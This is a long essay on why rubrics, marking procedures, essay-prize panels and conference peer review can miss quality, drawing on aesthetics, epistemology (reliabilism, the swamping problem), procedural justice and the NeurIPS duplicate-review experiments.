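This argument applies to an evaluation of merit only if the work's merit depends partly on its aesthetic qualities. Sibley separates verdicts on merit from aesthetic judgements, both in a footnote to the 1959 paper and in a later essay, *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic* (2001). The added premise is easy to accept for a poem but harder for a laboratory report. A checklist might also be useful without guaranteeing anything. If nine in ten vases with certain features are delicate, a judge can use those features and accept some errors.

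The organisers could instead put the aesthetic term into the rubric and award ten points if a poem is "tightly knit". The rubric then names the right quality, but the judge needs taste to apply it, and so does anyone checking whether the judge applied it properly. Sibley concludes in a later essay that mechanical tests and appeals to rules cannot confirm that an aesthetic judgement is true. Adding the term therefore improves what the rubric covers but makes it harder to verify that the judge followed the rubric.

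*Aesthetic Appraisal* defends Sibley's claim and dismisses the common rebuttals as specious. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* goes further and argues that the aesthetic qualities of even very similar works are incommensurable, so people have no rational basis for ranking them. If that is correct, a panel could not justify ranking one poem above another, and a critic could not justify calling that ranking wrong. Sibley's own claim is weaker and allows that a panel can be wrong.

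### Overall impressions and mark sheets

University markers face a similar difficulty. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) compares two ways of marking essays, designs and other work with no single correct answer. In *analytic* marking, the marker judges the work on each criterion in a fixed list and combines the results, usually by a formula. In *holistic* marking, the marker forms an overall judgement first and then refers to criteria to explain it.

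Sadler reports that experienced markers often find that the grade calculated from the criteria conflicts with their overall impression of the work. An essay that strikes the marker as brilliant may miss full marks because it is not outstanding on every criterion. Another may do well on every criterion and still seem mediocre. Some markers then alter the marks for individual criteria until the total matches their overall impression. The finished sheet appears to show how they reached the grade, but they decided on the grade first, which is not the official procedure. Others accept the calculated grade and ignore their overall impression.

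A sound procedure can miss quality partly because a list of criteria is only a sample of those that could apply. Published lists for written work commonly have between 6 and 12 items, but Sadler collected more than 50 from such lists and did not think he had them all. An essay may be good because of something that is not on the marker's list. Counting it breaks an implicit contract with the students, who were told what would earn marks, but ignoring it means the grade misses the quality. Some criteria may also be impossible to put into words. Sadler calls the general problem *indeterminacy*, meaning that the criteria and the formula cannot produce a fully valid grade for every work, however careful the marker is.

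Sadler proposes a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or create a work that is clearly outstanding but does not excel on every criterion, or one that is strong on every criterion but clearly not of high quality. Some lists might pass, such as effectiveness, efficiency and robustness when a student's task is to design a method for solving a class of technical problems. Those three criteria may be all that quality consists of in such tasks, and Sadler excludes them from his criticism.

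His evidence comes from conversations with academics, and he did not measure how often the two kinds of marking conflict. We also can't tell from a conflict alone which of them is wrong. Sadler favours properly conducted holistic judgement because it can take more into account, and he concludes that the fuller account of a work is the truer one. But an overall impression can also include irrelevant influences, and Sadler himself lists personal knowledge of the student, the quality of the essays marked just before, and drift towards leniency or severity in a long session. Studies of human panels have measured some of these effects. When a marker thinks an essay is better than its total, the rubric may have left out a merit, or the marker may simply like the student. Marking each criterion separately doesn't fully prevent this, since each mark also requires judgement.

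The evaluation theorists Robert Stake and Thomas Schwandt draw a broader contrast between *quality as measured* and *quality as experienced*. Evaluators measure quality by comparing a thing with explicit standards, at some distance from anyone's experience of it, as when an inspector judges a school by test scores and attendance. A visitor who spends a week in one classroom might learn that the pupils have become afraid to ask questions, which the scores and attendance figures would not show. But that week might have been unusual, and another visitor might have noticed different things. In *Development of Evaluation Centers and Training of Evaluators*, Stake objects that evaluation has relied too heavily on criteria, standards and tests, and argues that evaluators also need what he calls episodic thinking. Stake and Schwandt connect the demand for standards with confrontations, in which few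 people will accept an opponent's personal perception of quality.

### The case for written rules

Written criteria have advantages that a more sensitive judgement may lack. Students who see the criteria beforehand know what the task requires. Markers apply the same template to everyone, and a student who disagrees with a grade can ask how the marker reached it. Rules can also improve accuracy. Sadler notes that in some fields formulas have predicted outcomes at least as well as experts, though in others experts have consistently done better. He doubts that the finding applies to marking essays, because the formulas were tested against independent outcomes or measurements, which marking lacks.

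A more ambitious defence of rules is that a belief is rational only if it follows from the evidence by appropriate rules. The philosopher Harold Brown described this view in 1988 as the *classical model* and criticised it. In one example from Siegel (2002), *Rationality And Judgment*, it is rational to conclude that Amsterdam is in Europe because Amsterdam is in the Netherlands, the Netherlands is in Europe, and the conclusion follows by the rule that if *a* is in *b* and *b* is in *c*, then *a* is in *c*.

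Brown objects that a reasoner also has to choose the rule. If that choice needs a further rule, that rule needs another, and so on without end. If it needs no rule, the choice is arbitrary under the model. Brown therefore makes judgement central, by which he means the ability to weigh evidence and reach a reasonable decision without following rules. To exercise it, people must know the subject, have the relevant skill and submit their conclusions to other experts for criticism. Trudy Govier, a philosopher who works on argument, agrees that any activity reaches a point where there are no more rules to follow.

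Siegel accepts that people cannot consult a rule at every step. But he argues that telling good judgements from bad requires criteria, which require consistency. Govier, for example, thought a teacher had been wrong to ask nine-year-olds to write an essay evaluating their own character and goals. If she was right, her reasons must apply to nine-year-olds in general, not only to her own daughter or on days when she was in a bad mood. This consistency amounts to a rule to treat like cases alike, even if nobody has it in mind when judging.

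Siegel's argument succeeds against the idea that judgement is free of all rules, but it gives less support to the essay rubric. The rule "treat like cases alike" requires a judge to give equally good essays the same mark, but it does not specify which essays are equally good. A judge could follow it perfectly while undervaluing originality in every essay. Brown's regress is also a problem for anyone who hopes to write a rubric so complete that applying it needs no judgement.

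Relying on experts instead of a rubric does not rule out error either. Brown holds that a judgement is rational if informed and skilled people have discussed it with their peers and revised it, though he accepts that it may be mistaken. Siegel replies that no such procedure can guarantee even a rational judgement, because rationality depends partly on what the experts conclude and why. If two expert groups followed Brown's steps and reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence, his account would seem to make both conclusions rational, although at most one could be true.

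### Weights that change the winner

A panel can get every mark right and still choose the wrong essay when it adds them up. Suppose two essays compete for the foundation's prize, and both judges agree on the marks in the table. The original weights come from the foundation's rubric, and the revised weights move ten points from evidence to argument.

| Criterion | Essay A, out of 10 | Essay B, out of 10 | Original weight | Revised weight |
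|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Argument | 9 | 7 | 40 | 50 |
| Evidence | 6 | 9 | 30 | 20 |
| Clarity | 6 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Originality | 9 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total for A** | | | **75** | **78** |
| **Total for B** | | | **76** | **74** |

Essay B wins under the original weights and Essay A under the revised ones. Each point of weight moved from evidence to argument gains A half a mark on B. Moving two points produces a tie, and moving any more gives A the prize, yet few people could explain why evidence deserves 30 points and not 27. If A really is the better essay, judges who mark perfectly and apply the original rubric exactly will choose the wrong one.

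A criterion's influence on the ranking may also differ from its stated weight. If evidence has a weight of 30 but every entrant gets 7 or 8 out of 10 for it, it can separate two totals by at most 3 points. Originality, with a weight of only 10, can separate them by 9 points if its marks range from 1 to 10.

Adding marks is itself a choice, and it lets a high mark on one criterion make up for a low mark on another, which is sometimes wrong. An essay that barely addresses the set question should not recover its marks through good presentation. Scriven describes *bars*, minimum levels that a candidate must reach whatever their other strengths. A bar of 7 for evidence would eliminate Essay A under any weights. Sadler also discusses the opposite rule, under which an outstanding level on one criterion is enough for a high grade. If 9 for argument were enough, Essay A would qualify and Essay B would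 not. Adding also ignores interactions between criteria. An original claim may be worth a lot when the evidence supports it and very little when it doesn't, but a sum gives originality the same credit either way. Six criteria form 15 pairs that might interact like this.

Panels face a similar choice when they combine judges' verdicts. Suppose an essay should pass only if both its argument and its evidence are satisfactory. One judge approves of both, another only of the argument, and a third only of the evidence. The essay passes by two to one on each criterion if the panel votes on them separately, but fails by two to one if the judges vote on the essay as a whole.

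The foundation may define "best" by its weights, in which case the weights cannot be wrong. But it should then announce the winner as the highest scorer under its rubric, and it can no longer claim that one essay is best independently of that rubric. It could instead argue that weights rarely matter much. Sadler mentions research on formulas for expert judgement in which equal or even random weights did almost as well as carefully calculated ones. That is reassuring about a formula's average performance, but a prize may depend on one close comparison.

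Scriven points out that an evaluator can avoid weights by publishing a profile, with a separate result for each criterion, but that a profile is not enough when somebody has to choose one winner. The evaluator can then at least vary the weights within a reasonable range and see whether the winner changes. If one essay scores at least as high as another on every criterion and higher on one, no set of positive weights can rank it below the other.

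### Narrowing the procedure until it cannot miss

A critic could accept all these examples and still argue that a wrong verdict always means there was a fault in the procedure. If the critic means that a procedure is sound only if it reaches the correct verdict, then nobody could check the procedure without already knowing the answer. The same difficulty is behind Gustafsson's objection.

Reliabilism connects justification with truth, but it requires only that a process produce a high proportion of true beliefs, so a reliable panel can still be wrong. To use reliabilism against the river-port panel, the critic has to argue that the panel used an unreliable process on that occasion.

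The reliability of the judges' process depends on how it is described. Suppose that judges marking essays under the foundation's rules pick the better essay 90% of the time, but that the rate falls to 20% when the essays contain invented figures and no checking is allowed. Both descriptions fit what the judges did. The narrowest description is marking this essay against its rival on that afternoon. Only one comparison fits it, so the process is right either 100% of the time or never, and "reliable" then just means "right".

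Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this *generality problem* against reliabilism in 1998. In their example, Smith sees a maple tree through a window and believes that there is a maple nearby. The process that produced her belief can be classed as vision, as identifying trees by the shape of their leaves, or as responding to one exact pattern of light on the retina. These types differ in reliability, so reliabilism can't be used to judge her belief until someone specifies which type counts. Conee and Feldman require that the choice of type be principled, give sensible results and remain faithful to reliabilism, and they argue that no proposal meets all three requirements.

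Some reliabilists answer that psychology can identify the relevant process as the one that actually occurs in Smith's mind. Others describe the process as forming a particular belief on the basis of particular evidence. They add that their opponents need something similar, because evidentialists also have to explain what makes a belief rest on some evidence and not on other evidence. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

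Evaluators have an advantage over Smith because they can write their procedure down. The foundation can state the steps, and the kinds of essay for which it claims they work, before it looks at any results. It might claim that evaluators who follow its rules will pick the better essay in at least 85% of comparisons overall, and in at least 75% when the essays rely on archives. Anyone can then test both claims. This doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because the foundation could have chosen other groups of essays. But it stops a critic from redefining the procedure after each mistake and the foundation from excusing each mistake as a special case.

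### Checking one procedure against another

Another critic doubts that anyone can know when a sound procedure has missed quality. Anyone who says that the panel chose the wrong essay must have found this out by rereading it, searching the archive or asking other critics, and these are procedures too. So people seem only ever to compare one procedure's verdict with another's, never with quality itself.

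This is a form of the *problem of the criterion*, which goes back to the ancient sceptics. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm divided it into two questions, which things people know and how they can tell whether they know something. Answering either seems to require answering the other. The experimenter's regress is the same circle applied to scientific instruments. In Chisholm's terms, *methodists* start from a general criterion, *particularists* start from particular cases they take themselves to know, and sceptics reject both starting points. Chisholm was a particularist and admitted that he could not defend this choice without begging the question.

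The critic is right that people can assess quality only through procedures, but it doesn't follow that all procedures are equally good or that there is nothing for them to get right. An archive search and a panel's reading can go wrong for different reasons. An elegant style may sway the judges, but it doesn't affect whether a ledger contains certain figures. When the search doesn't find the figures, the best explanation is that the author invented them, and the disagreement between the two procedures doesn't explain the result. People make the same distinction about prices. Scriven notes that even when a property has a well-established market value, an adviser can show that it is overpriced by finding a better one for less.

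Agreement can even reveal how accurate procedures are when nobody has the right answers. Suppose three panels each say which of two essays is better, over many pairs. They make errors independently, and each panel's chance of being right, *a*, *b* or *c*, is the same for every pair. The first two panels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)*

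If the first and second panels agree on 82% of pairs, and the third agrees with each of them on 74%, then the first two are right 90% of the time and the third is right 80% of the time. We can calculate these accuracies from the three rates of agreement, without knowing in advance which essays were better.

However, accuracies of 10%, 10% and 20% would produce exactly the same rates of agreement, so three panels that are nearly always wrong can agree with one another as often as three that are nearly always right. To rule this out, the foundation has to trust that the panels do better than chance, or be sure of the right verdict in a few clear cases, such as an essay with a sound argument against the same essay with half its pages missing. Starting from clear cases is the particularist's approach. It doesn't answer the sceptic, but it assumes much less than knowing the right verdict on every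 pair.

The calculation also fails if the panels share a source of error. Three panels that all reward length will agree more often than their accuracy warrants. Sadler raises a related worry that the only check on an overall judgement of an essay's quality is another person's judgement. The foundation can't consult an archive to settle whether an argument is profound, so it can only look for judges who are unlikely to make the same mistakes, for instance because they trained elsewhere, don't know the author and haven't seen the first panel's marks.

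## What a procedure adds to an accurate verdict

When a panel breaks its rules but still chooses the best essay, the losing entrants' grounds for complaint are less obvious, and so is any reason to care how the panel reached its verdict.

### Luck, clairvoyance and bad reasons

A judge who tosses a coin to choose between two finalists may pick the better essay, but only by luck, just as William was lucky when he correctly guessed how his coin would land.

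The philosopher Laurence BonJour invented a harder case in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). Norman is a clairvoyant who, in the right conditions, is completely reliable about certain subjects. He has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general or his own power. He comes to believe that the President is in New York City. He is right, and his power produced the belief, but he has no reason to hold it. BonJour thinks readers will deny that Norman knows where the President is, which would mean that a reliable process is not enough for knowledge. He chose clairvoyance instead of ordinary sight because people normally have good reason to trust their eyes. If readers say that a woman who sees a train coming knows it is coming, they may be relying on that reason.

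Zalabardo (2006), in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, replies that clairvoyance skews the test in the other direction. Many people are convinced that clairvoyance doesn't exist, so they may still treat Norman's belief as a wild guess even when asked to suppose that his power is real. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several other reliabilist replies to BonJour fail, and proposes instead that a higher-order consideration defeats Norman's justification.

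An essay judge like Norman is less puzzling, because other people can keep a record of her verdicts. Suppose the foundation tests her on ten pairs of essays where it already knows which is better, and she gets all ten right. Someone tossing a coin would do that about once in 1,024 attempts, so the foundation has a reason to trust her that Norman never had for trusting himself. (If it tested 200 coin-tossers, though, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one got all ten right.) She still couldn't tell a losing entrant what was wrong with his essay.

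Another judge can give a reason for his choices, but it is a bad one. He prefers the longer essay. Stronger students usually write more, so he picks the better of two essays 80% of the time. Then the foundation sets a limit of 2,000 words, nearly everyone writes up to it, and his method becomes no better than flipping a coin. His earlier success was not quite luck, since it could have lasted for decades while the better essays were usually longer, and this makes it easy to mistake for skill. His past accuracy would not have exposed the problem. To find it, the foundation would have had to show him a good short essay beside a bad long one. Language models used as judges can also be right for reasons other than those people would give.

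### The good cup and the good machine

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, Plato's answer is that knowledge, unlike true belief, is tied down. A traveller who merely believes may lose confidence and turn back if the road at first seems to lead the wrong way.

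Linda Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), sharpened the puzzle with the example of an espresso machine. A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good, whereas a tap that drips reliably is not good. But if two cups of espresso taste equally good, the one from the reliable machine is no better than the one from a machine that usually fails. Any other value the machine has, such as being a beautiful antique, doesn't improve the coffee either.

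This is a difficulty for reliabilists. If knowledge is just true belief from a reliable process, and a reliable process adds nothing to a belief that is already true, then knowledge is worth no more than a true belief from an unreliable process. Philosophers call this the *swamping problem*, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. According to a Harvard University course handout, the name doesn't suit Zagzebski's version, since a reliable machine doesn't improve a bad cup either. The argument rests on the assumption that true belief is all that matters in inquiry. Someone who makes the same assumption about the essay prize will say that careful judging adds nothing once the best essay has won.

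Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, reply that a reliable process makes further true beliefs more probable. They imagine a driver who must take the right turn at two forks to reach Larissa on time and who relies on a navigation system. The system gives the correct instruction at the first fork, whether because it is reliable or by chance. If the reliable system is right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 50%, the driver's chance of a correct instruction at the second fork is 95% with one and 50% with the other, although the first instruction was equally true. In general,

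*P(later true beliefs | true belief from a reliable process) > P(later true beliefs | true belief from an unreliable process)*

This depends on the same kind of problem coming up again, the same method still being available, the person tending to use it again, and the method staying reliable in similar situations. The essay prize would meet these four conditions if the foundation ran it every year with the same rules, similar judges and similar entries.

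The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that inquirers don't value true beliefs they might acquire later. Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, answers with the example of a traveller who faces three junctions and accepts a local man's offer to guide him. If a friend tells the traveller that the guide is right about the first junction only by luck, the traveller will surely hesitate to follow him any further. Olsson compares the value of a reliable process to that of a favourable medical test, which is good news because it indicates health, even though it doesn't make the patient healthy.

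Goldman and Olsson acknowledge that their reply sidesteps the swamping problem. They compare the whole situation of having a reliable process with that of lacking one, and don't claim that the process makes the particular belief any better. They also accept that their four conditions hold normally but not always. Suppose a foundation awards a single essay prize and then closes, and its judges never judge again. On this reply, careful reading would add no more to a correct verdict than a coin toss would. The reply therefore doesn't explain why the entrants would still object to the coin.

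Another objection is that a reliable process is just as likely to be right in future when its latest result is false. If a panel that is usually right chooses the wrong winner this year, its prospects for next year seem equally good. Olsson answers that people are somewhat less likely to reuse a method after it has visibly failed, and that a true belief has a value of its own which a false one lacks. Both points are fair, but the second treats the value of getting this verdict right as separate from the value of having a good method for the next one, so it doesn't explain how the method improves the verdict.

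Olsson's earlier reply, in *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge* (2007), is closer to Plato's. A later false belief can destroy an earlier true one, whereas an undrinkable espresso does nothing to the good one before it. When the navigation system sends the driver down a dead end, she starts to doubt the correct direction it gave her at the first fork. This happens only if she remembers where she got her beliefs and is willing to give them up. Likewise, if a panel makes several absurd awards, people may stop believing that its one good winner deserved the prize.

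Goldman prefers a psychological explanation. People first value reliable processes for their results and later come to value them independently of those results, much as they think a kind act is better when it comes from a good motive than from a bad one. He and Olsson concede that this doesn't happen with everything useful. Nobody thinks headache relief is better because it came from an aspirin. Their account may explain why people value a well-founded verdict without showing that they are right to do so.

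Zagzebski answers by giving up the comparison with a machine. She holds that a belief belongs to a person as an act does, and that someone who reaches the truth out of love of truth deserves credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a thing's history can sometimes make it more valuable, as when people prize Princess Diana's dress above an exact replica. By this standard, a panel that finds the best essay through skill achieves something that a coin-tosser does not. That is a reason to admire the judges, but it doesn't account for the entrants, who wanted more from the judges than admirable skill.

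### What judges owe the people they judge

Legal philosophers disagree about whether a fair procedure matters apart from its results. *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory* (Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott, 2021) describes Ronald Dworkin as an influential defender of the *instrumental* view. In his view, a court that mistakenly denies people their legal rights does them "moral harm", and procedures are just when they guard against that harm. He saw no further moral harm in the procedure itself, so a hearing matters only if it helps to prevent mistakes. The economic theorist Richard Posner also valued procedures for preventing errors, but he weighed the cost of errors to society against the expense of avoiding them. Dworkin was less willing to make that trade-off. According to the Blog of the APA's *Why Care About Fair Legal Procedures?* (2024), he thought that protecting the innocent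 justified large expense, and that the law should spread any remaining risk of error fairly instead of exposing some people to more of it than others.

Denise Meyerson argues that preventing mistakes isn't enough to explain why hearings matter. Even if a defendant's guilt is so plain from the evidence that nothing he could say would alter the verdict, it still seems wrong to convict him without letting him take part. An instrumentalist can answer that courts are bad at telling which cases are that plain, so a rule that everyone gets a hearing will prevent more mistakes than one with exceptions. An instrumentalist can also say that people's reactions to this odd case carry over from ordinary trials, where hearings do prevent mistakes, which is the same kind of reply Zalabardo makes about Norman. The first answer is a good reason for having the rule, but it doesn't explain the sense that the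 court has wronged this defendant.

Those who share Meyerson's doubts about instrumentalism still have to say what the wrong is. Antony Duff and Jeremy Waldron think it is a failure to respect the defendant as someone who can reason and explain himself. Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie defend a *relational* view, on which people's self-respect depends partly on how their community treats them. They draw on research led by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people care about how an authority treated them as well as whether they won.

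People can feel fairly treated when they were not, which is a problem for the relational view. A court could be courteous to everyone and still ignore what they said. The Blog of the APA cites work by Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep that questions how closely people's impressions follow what officials do. Satisfaction surveys are therefore weak evidence that a procedure was fair, though they help show whether people felt respected, which is part of what matters on the relational view.

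In the essay prize, respecting the entrants would involve at least giving them reasons, treating them consistently and letting them challenge a mark. Reasons let an entrant check whether the mark is based on something in the essay. If a judge says an essay ignores the harbour strike when it spends three pages on the strike, the entrant has found a mistake. But reasons a judge makes up afterwards to hide favouritism towards a former pupil don't help the other entrants check their marks.

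Consistency can matter even when it conflicts with accuracy. Suppose the judges wrongly deduct five points from each of two entrants for an unusual style of footnote, then restore one entrant's points because they know her. Her mark is now correct, and the panel's marks are more accurate overall. But the other entrant has a new complaint, that the judges corrected the mistake for her and not for him.

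The chance to challenge a decision has a long history in law. The common law's two classic rules of fair procedure are the rule against bias and the hearing rule, which requires that people get a fair opportunity to put their case. In 1723 an English judge remarked that even God had not condemned Adam before calling on him to answer. Meyerson and colleagues explain that the requirements of the hearing rule vary with the circumstances. A criminal trial may need a full oral hearing with lawyers, while written submissions may be enough when an official refuses to renew a licence. An essay prize could reasonably offer less than either, perhaps one written query that a fresh judge has to answer.

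Fairness can also require judges to ignore useful information. Ehrenberg (2003), in *Procedural Justice and Information in Conflict-Resolving Institutions*, argues that a just procedure for settling conflicts must limit even relevant information. Suppose judges pick the better essay 92% of the time when they know the entrants' past prizes, and 90% of the time when the essays are anonymous. The foundation might still remove the names, because an unknown student should not lose to a rival's reputation. It would then accept two more mistakes in every hundred comparisons for the sake of fairness. On a strictly instrumental view, it could justify that only by some other benefit, such as a fairer spread of the mistakes.

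### Judging a decision by its outcome

People often confuse the two questions, judging a decision by its outcome. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in five studies, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with the outcomes. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The patient recovers in some versions and dies in others. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had.

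They still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good. In other versions, they rated the decision-maker as more competent or were more willing to let that person decide for them. With the gambles, they also thought better of a choice when the rejected option had turned out badly. Students who were asked whether outcomes should affect their judgements said no, but their judgements still depended on the outcomes.

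In this design, judging the decision by its outcome is a mistake. The doctor could not have known whether this patient would be among the 8%, so if operating was reasonable on the evidence available beforehand, the patient's death doesn't make it unreasonable. The same mistake can make a bad decision look good. If the former pupil's essay turns out to be the best, that doesn't show that the judge who favoured the pupil read carefully.

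Outside such experiments, people rarely know everything the decision-maker knew, and then the outcome can be fair evidence. Suppose a panel is either careful, and right 90% of the time, or careless, and right 50% of the time, and an outsider thinks the two equally likely. The outsider then learns of one wrong verdict. By Bayes' rule,

*P(careful | wrong) = 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17*

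so a single mistake should lower the outsider's confidence from 50% to about 17%. If an honest record of the judging had already made the outsider 99% sure that the panel was careful, the same mistake would lower that only to about 95%. The more someone already knows about how the judges worked, the less the outcome can add.

A large set of outcomes can outweigh even a good record of conduct. If the procedure is right in 90% of comparisons, as the foundation claims, a check of 100 comparisons should find about ten mistakes. Only about one such check in 500 would find twenty or more. If a check does find that many and the judges followed every rule, the rules are probably less adequate than the foundation believed.

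However, the foundation has to choose the comparisons without regard to how they turned out. If it looks only at verdicts that losing entrants complained about, it will find many mistakes even in a good procedure, because hardly anyone complains about a correct verdict. The kind of mistake also matters. A patient's death from an allergy recorded in his notes is evidence that the doctor didn't read them, but a death from a rare reaction that no test could have predicted is not.

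### Choosing what to put first

How much procedure an evaluation needs beyond what accuracy requires depends mostly on whether anyone has a claim to be treated properly. Nobody has such a claim when a geologist ranks ore samples, so an instrument that finds the richest sample 95% of the time is better than one that finds it 85% of the time, even if no one can explain how it works. Procedure matters here only as evidence of future accuracy. It matters more when the samples change, because a method that relied on an accidental feature of the old samples may fail on the new ones. A developer who uses a language model to grade draft answers is in a similar position, since a draft has no claim to be treated properly.

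Procedure matters most when accuracy can do little to settle a decision. If a college has one place left and two equally qualified applicants, studying their files for another week will not improve on a fair draw. The same is true when good critics remain divided over two essays, or when, as in a lottery, there is no right answer apart from the procedure. The people affected can still demand that nobody rig the draw or change the rules halfway through.

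Criminal trials, school examinations and decisions about welfare benefits need both sound procedure and accurate judgement. A mistake does serious harm to a particular person, who is also entitled to reasons and a chance to reply. A slightly lower error rate would not justify giving up the defendant's hearing, but a courteous hearing would be worse than useless if the court convicted at random. One workable rule is to treat the essential protections as minimum requirements, like Scriven's minimum levels for candidates, and then choose the most accurate procedure that meets them. The Blog of the APA raises a harder case, in which an AI tool helps judges reach more accurate decisions without making the procedure less fair, but defendants distrust it. On the relational view, their distrust counts against using the tool, though a person it would have saved from a wrongful conviction has a strong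 claim in favour of using it.

The standards for both procedure and accuracy should rise with the stakes. For a £50 essay prize, a few honest sentences of feedback and a judge with no friends among the entrants may be enough. If the winner also gets a university place, the foundation ought to let entrants challenge their marks, and it should test its judges on essays whose quality it has established by other means.

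## What checks on human panels have found

To test its judges, a foundation needs some essays whose quality it already knows. Researchers who study real panels rarely have work of known quality, so they compare the panel's verdicts with a proxy, such as a second panel's verdict, a paper's later citation count, or the ratings of trained experts. Any of these proxies can be wrong. A few studies avoid proxies by checking whether something that plainly should not affect a verdict does.

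### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS is one of the main annual machine learning conferences. At least three reviewers score each submitted paper from 1 to 10, and an area chair oversees their discussion and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. In 2014, the program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. They report the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated it as program chairs in 2021, this time without telling the committees that any paper had a duplicate, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

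| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Splits expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half the accepted papers would therefore have been different if another committee of the same kind had chosen them. Random selection at the 2021 acceptance rate would have replaced 77% of them. The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 of the duplicated papers. The 2021 total includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

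The second committee is another run of the same procedure, not a standard of quality, but comparing its decisions with the first committee's still gives an upper limit on the procedure's accuracy. If each paper either deserves acceptance or doesn't, exactly one committee is wrong whenever the two disagree, so at least 203 of the 1,764 decisions in 2021 (11.5%) were wrong. The true number could be much higher, because two committees that agree may both be mistaken.

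The 23% disagreement between the two committees can give a rough estimate of their accuracy. If both committees do better than chance, are equally accurate on every paper and make independent errors, each is right about 87% of the time. On the same assumptions, only 13% of the papers deserve acceptance. Because good papers are this rare, only about half of the papers a committee accepts deserve it, even though the committee is fairly accurate. Real committees probably share some errors, in which case they are less accurate than this.

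These calculations assume that every paper has a right answer, which is doubtful near the borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs responsible for the split papers what they thought had happened, and received comments on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7%, the chair thought the other committee was right. Chairs had also marked some decisions as ones they would not mind seeing moved up or down a level. The split rate falls from 23% to 16% if splits that such a move would have removed are treated as agreements.

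Other splits were clearly mistakes. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof, or very similar earlier work, that the other had missed. The program chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what reviewers think, so a verdict on it can be checked against the paper itself. Unanimous committees could also be wrong. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

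The two committees sometimes had different evidence. Authors saw both sets of reviews, and in 50 cases they replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the 2014 splits in the reviewers' scores. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

*score = what reviewers share about the paper + the reviewer's general severity or leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper*

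The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. A reviewer's severity is easy to correct by adding a little to all of that reviewer's scores. Half of the variation that remains comes from opinions particular to one reviewer.

Cortes and Lawrence call the part of a score that reviewers share "objective quality", but it includes any bias the reviewers have in common, as does the "true score" of classical test theory. Half is therefore a generous estimate of how much of a reviewer's score reflects quality.

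Averaging several reviewers' scores should reduce the effect of individual opinion. With these variances, the averages of two independent groups of three reviewers should have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the averages rise and fall exactly together. The actual correlation between the two committees' averages was 0.55. A likely reason is that reviewers on a committee discuss the paper and influence one another, so their three reviews contain less information than three independent opinions would. The organisers of an essay prize have the same reason to make judges score separately before they discuss the entries.

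### Chance in an idealised review system

A journal can turn the same reviews into decisions in different ways, and some may leave more to chance than others. Esarey (2017), in *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, compared several of these ways by simulating journals. Every simulated reviewer gives an honest opinion, and nobody picks reviewers to get a particular result. Their opinions still differ because they have different preferences and limited time, and can make errors. Any two people's rankings of the papers have a correlation of 0.5, which Esarey notes is more agreement than studies of real reviewers usually find.

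The main simulation has 50,000 papers and 500 readers, three of whom act as reviewers and a fourth as editor. Esarey compares four ways of deciding: the reviewers must be unanimous, a majority of reviewers must agree, the editor also has a vote, or the editor averages all four opinions and ignores the votes. In each case he sets the reviewers' standards so that the journal accepts about 10% of papers. If each reviewer recommends only the papers they consider in the top tenth, the journal accepts far fewer than a tenth, because reviewers seldom pick the same ones. Under the unanimity rule, each reviewer has to recommend their top 30% for the journal to reach its 10% acceptance rate.

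Esarey measures a paper's quality by its average percentile among the 500 readers. Under every system, most accepted papers have an average below 0.9, and he concludes that the average reader would not place them in the top tenth. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. When readers disagree, averages bunch towards the middle and very few papers reach 0.9. On the simulation's assumptions, a paper's average is

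*average percentile = Φ(z/√3)*

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the paper exceeds the mean on what readers share, and Φ converts standard deviations into percentiles. Only about 1.3% of papers then average 0.9 or more. An editor who somehow accepted exactly the best-liked tenth would still find that most of them fell below 0.9.

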